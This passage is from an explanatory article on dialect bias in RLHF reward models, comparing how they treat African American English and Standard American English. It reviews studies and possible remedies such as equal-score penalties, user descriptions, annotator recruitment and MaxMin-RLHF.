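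A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by letting users choose the dialect. The preference data could include prompts that ask for AAE, with the AAE reply labelled as better, and prompts that ask for SAE, with the SAE reply labelled as better. Rewarding both dialects equally wouldn't be enough, because the optimal policy would then keep the starting model's mix of dialects, and a model that never wrote AAE would still never write it.

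### Why dialect and length need different standards

The same content can be expressed in different dialects, so equal scores across dialects are a sensible requirement when a reward model judges whether an answer is correct or safe. Equal scores would be a poor standard for length, because a 300-word explanation and a 30-word one rarely have the same content, and a user may reasonably want one and not the other. A better standard for length is that padding alone doesn't raise or lower the reward.

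The average annotator is also a better judge of length than of dialect. Most people sometimes want a short answer and sometimes a long one, so an annotator can usually judge length on the user's behalf, but most annotators will never need a reply in AAE. Suppose AAE speakers provide 10% of the labels on replies to AAE prompts and choose the AAE reply 60% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. In the pooled labels, the AAE reply wins 33% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.71 for SAE. The AAE speakers' own choices correspond to a bonus of 0.41 for AAE. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes each dialect half the time, the optimal policy under the pooled reward replies in AAE to fewer than one in a thousand of these prompts.

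Using only the AAE speakers' labels would reverse the outcome but still not make it fair to everyone. The bonus of 0.41 from their labels would lead the same policy to reply in AAE 98% of the time, although 40% of their choices were for SAE. A reward model can predict average preferences correctly and still produce a policy that rarely reflects a large minority of preferences.

For these reasons, it seems best to apply each standard to a different part of the problem. Equal accuracy suits AAE prompts, equal scores suit judgements of correctness and safety, and speakers should decide which dialect they get replies in.

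### Training a model to give equal scores

The most direct test of training for equal scores used language models that rate people's writing. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini the 2,019 pairs of AAE and SAE tweets that Groenwold and colleagues had collected. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in opposing pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. Each model rated each tweet five times, and the researchers used the most common score.

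They measured bias in two ways. Cohen's d shows which dialect scores higher on average. The counterfactual fairness gap is the average size of the difference within a pair, whichever direction it goes:

gap = (1/N) Σ |s(SAE) − s(AAE)|.

If the SAE tweet scores a point higher in half the pairs and a point lower in the rest, d is zero, but the gap is 1 before rescaling. A developer who wants equal scores within each pair, not just on average, needs to measure the gap.

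When the models rated tweets separately, they scored SAE tweets higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The effect sizes were mostly small to moderate, and some of the largest, 0.59 to 0.69, were for articulation. The differences were generally larger when the models rated both versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average, and naming the dialects in the prompt increased them further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Other versions of Llama didn't consistently show larger differences in side-by-side ratings when the prompt didn't name the dialects.

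Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of tweets, they trained the model to give both versions the score it had originally given the SAE version when rating it alone. When the model rated tweets separately, effect sizes fell for half of the 12 traits, including laziness and incoherence, but rose for others, including intelligence and articulation. When it rated them side by side, effect sizes fell for four traits and rose for eight. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation as successes, but its detailed results show the gap widening for both.

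The target scores came from separate ratings, which may explain why the training helped less with side-by-side ratings. That weakness would matter less for a conventional reward model than for a language model that labels preference pairs. Prompting the model to be fair sometimes reduced bias more than fine-tuning did, but the results depended on the prompt's wording and varied between runs.

A developer could adapt the idea to reward models by adding a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

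−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + λ[r(x, y_SAE) − r(x, y_AAE)]².

Here y_SAE and y_AAE are versions of the same reply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can change either score, so SAE doesn't serve as the reference, and the first term stops the model from giving everything the same score. The method depends on accurate translations. If rewording changes the meaning, as when "that request" became "no request", the penalty teaches the model to ignore a real difference. The correction could also cause bias substitution, for example by leaving a preference for formality that has the same effect as the earlier preference for SAE.

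Even if training equalizes scores, that may not be enough for fairness. Kondapally and colleagues caution that equal scores can hide the source of a bias, and that fairer treatment of AAE speakers also requires models to stop treating Black language as inferior.

### Describing the user to the reward model

If AAE speakers want different things from other users, a convenient solution would be to tell an existing reward model who is asking. Elle Yang tested this approach for other groups in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025). Seven reward models scored the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Yang converted each model's scores to percentages with the softmax function, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

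The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Part of this pattern may come from the size of the reward gaps. A gap of 1 between two answers becomes a 73–27 split, but halving every reward makes it 62–38. A model with small gaps will therefore seem to match groups whose members disagree among themselves, whichever answers it scores higher.

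Yang then added a description of a group to the prompt as a short biography, an instruction to answer like a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer. The effects were statistically significant but very small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the group better without the description. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to favour the stereotyped answer and one less likely.

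This failure isn't surprising, because ordinary preference data contains few cases where the same two responses get opposite labels because a different person is asking. Training on such data therefore does little to teach a reward model that the user matters. A description may shift every score for the prompt equally, which leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. Yang collected most of the data between July and September 2024, and newer reward models may use such descriptions better. None of the groups was defined by dialect.

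### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark, with social bias in 24 models, including some DPO policies. Higher scores correlated strongly with recognising safe and ethical responses (ρ = 0.80) and moderately with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not with avoiding stereotypes about gender (−0.37, not statistically significant). The correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models, and they disappear within a family.

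An overall bias score can also hide biases that cancel out. A Skywork reward model, earlier than those in the length tests, chose the sentence that went against a stereotype 49% of the time, which looks neutral. But the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Another model, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes best of the five that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. This preference resembles overcorrection for length. However, when the prompt explicitly told InternLM2-7B to continue the text, it strongly preferred the relevant sentence.

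Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't test dialect, but Mire and colleagues' published figures allow a rough check of whether more accurate reward models have smaller dialect gaps. Across their 17 models, the correlation between accuracy in SAE and the number of points lost in AAE is about 0.16. The more accurate models lost slightly more, if anything, but with so few models the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Picking a reward model with a high benchmark score would raise accuracy in both dialects, but there is no sign that it would narrow the gap between them.

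### Collecting preferences from AAE speakers

A standard based on agreement with speakers requires data from them, but measuring their preferences takes fairly little. About 385 independent comparisons are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often AAE speakers prefer one dialect. Preferences probably differ between medical advice and casual conversation, for example, so a developer might want separate estimates for different kinds of request. Estimates for five kinds would require about 1,900 comparisons.

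Training takes far more data. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate value differences that reward models had inherited from their base models. If dialect preferences are as persistent and each comparison takes a minute, labels at $15 an hour would cost $25,000, before recruitment and checking. A large developer could easily afford that, but finding the annotators may be harder. Finch and colleagues accepted every volunteer who met their criteria but, after some dropped out, had only 12 raters for text and 8 for speech.

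More data won't necessarily solve the problem. Mire and colleagues warn that racial biases from pretraining can persist beneath improved behaviour. They also argue that AAE speakers should have a say in how developers use their dialect, rather than only label responses.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer can keep a minority's preferences from disappearing into the average by training a reward model for each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward can't represent sufficiently different preferences. They propose training the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

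maximise over π: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is the reward model for group u.

Suppose some AAE speakers get a reward of 1 from an AAE reply and 0.4 from an SAE one, while others get 0 from AAE and 1 from SAE. Both groups write in AAE, so the policy treats them the same. If 90% of the speakers belong to the second group, a policy that maximises the average reward always replies in SAE, which gives the minority 0.4 and the majority 1. If we ignore the KL penalty, the MaxMin policy replies in AAE 37.5% of the time and gives both groups 0.625. Compared with always replying in SAE, this raises each minority speaker's reward by 0.225 and lowers each majority speaker's by 0.375.

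This result depends on comparing reward levels between groups, but preference pairs don't determine those levels. If 0.6 is added to all of the first group's rewards, they fit its choices just as well. But its members now get at least 1 whatever the policy does, so the second group is never better off than the first, and the MaxMin policy always replies in SAE. A developer has to put the groups on a common scale by some other means, such as asking people how satisfied they are with each reply, and the choice of scale can decide which group the method protects.

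The method also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025), which offers a way to combine preferences after training with less compute, points out that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. Applying the method to dialect also requires assigning people to groups, and a system that infers a user's group from their writing is doing the kind of profiling that worries Mire and colleagues. A setting that lets users choose the dialect of replies would avoid both the profiling and the compromise, because the policy could then give each person what they asked for.

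### What researchers have tried on reward models

No published study appears to have applied any of these remedies to a reward model and measured the effect on dialect disparities. Any tests so far have either applied them to reward models to address other problems or applied them to language models to address dialect disparities.

| Remedy | Tested on reward models? | Tested for AAE? | Main cost or weakness |
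|---|---|---|---|
| Training for equal scores | No | Yes, on trait ratings by a language model | Needs texts that match in meaning, and helped with only some traits |
| Describing the user in the prompt | Yes | No | Cheap, but had almost no useful effect |
| Labels from AAE speakers | No | No | Needs many annotators who use AAE |
| Separate rewards for groups | Yes, for other differences in preference | No | Several reward models, a common scale and a way to identify groups |
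| Activation steering | No | Yes, on language models | Raises the probability of AAE without showing whether users want it |

The closest thing to a test comes from two reward models in Mire and colleagues' audit. OffsetBias has the same base model as FsfairX and much of the same preference data, plus pairs meant to reduce other biases. It preferred SAE about as strongly as FsfairX did on replies to AAE prompts and more strongly on human-written pairs, and its accuracy fell 5 points in AAE, compared with 2 for FsfairX. The two models' training may also have differed in other ways, so the extra pairs didn't necessarily cause the larger bias, but they clearly didn't remove it.
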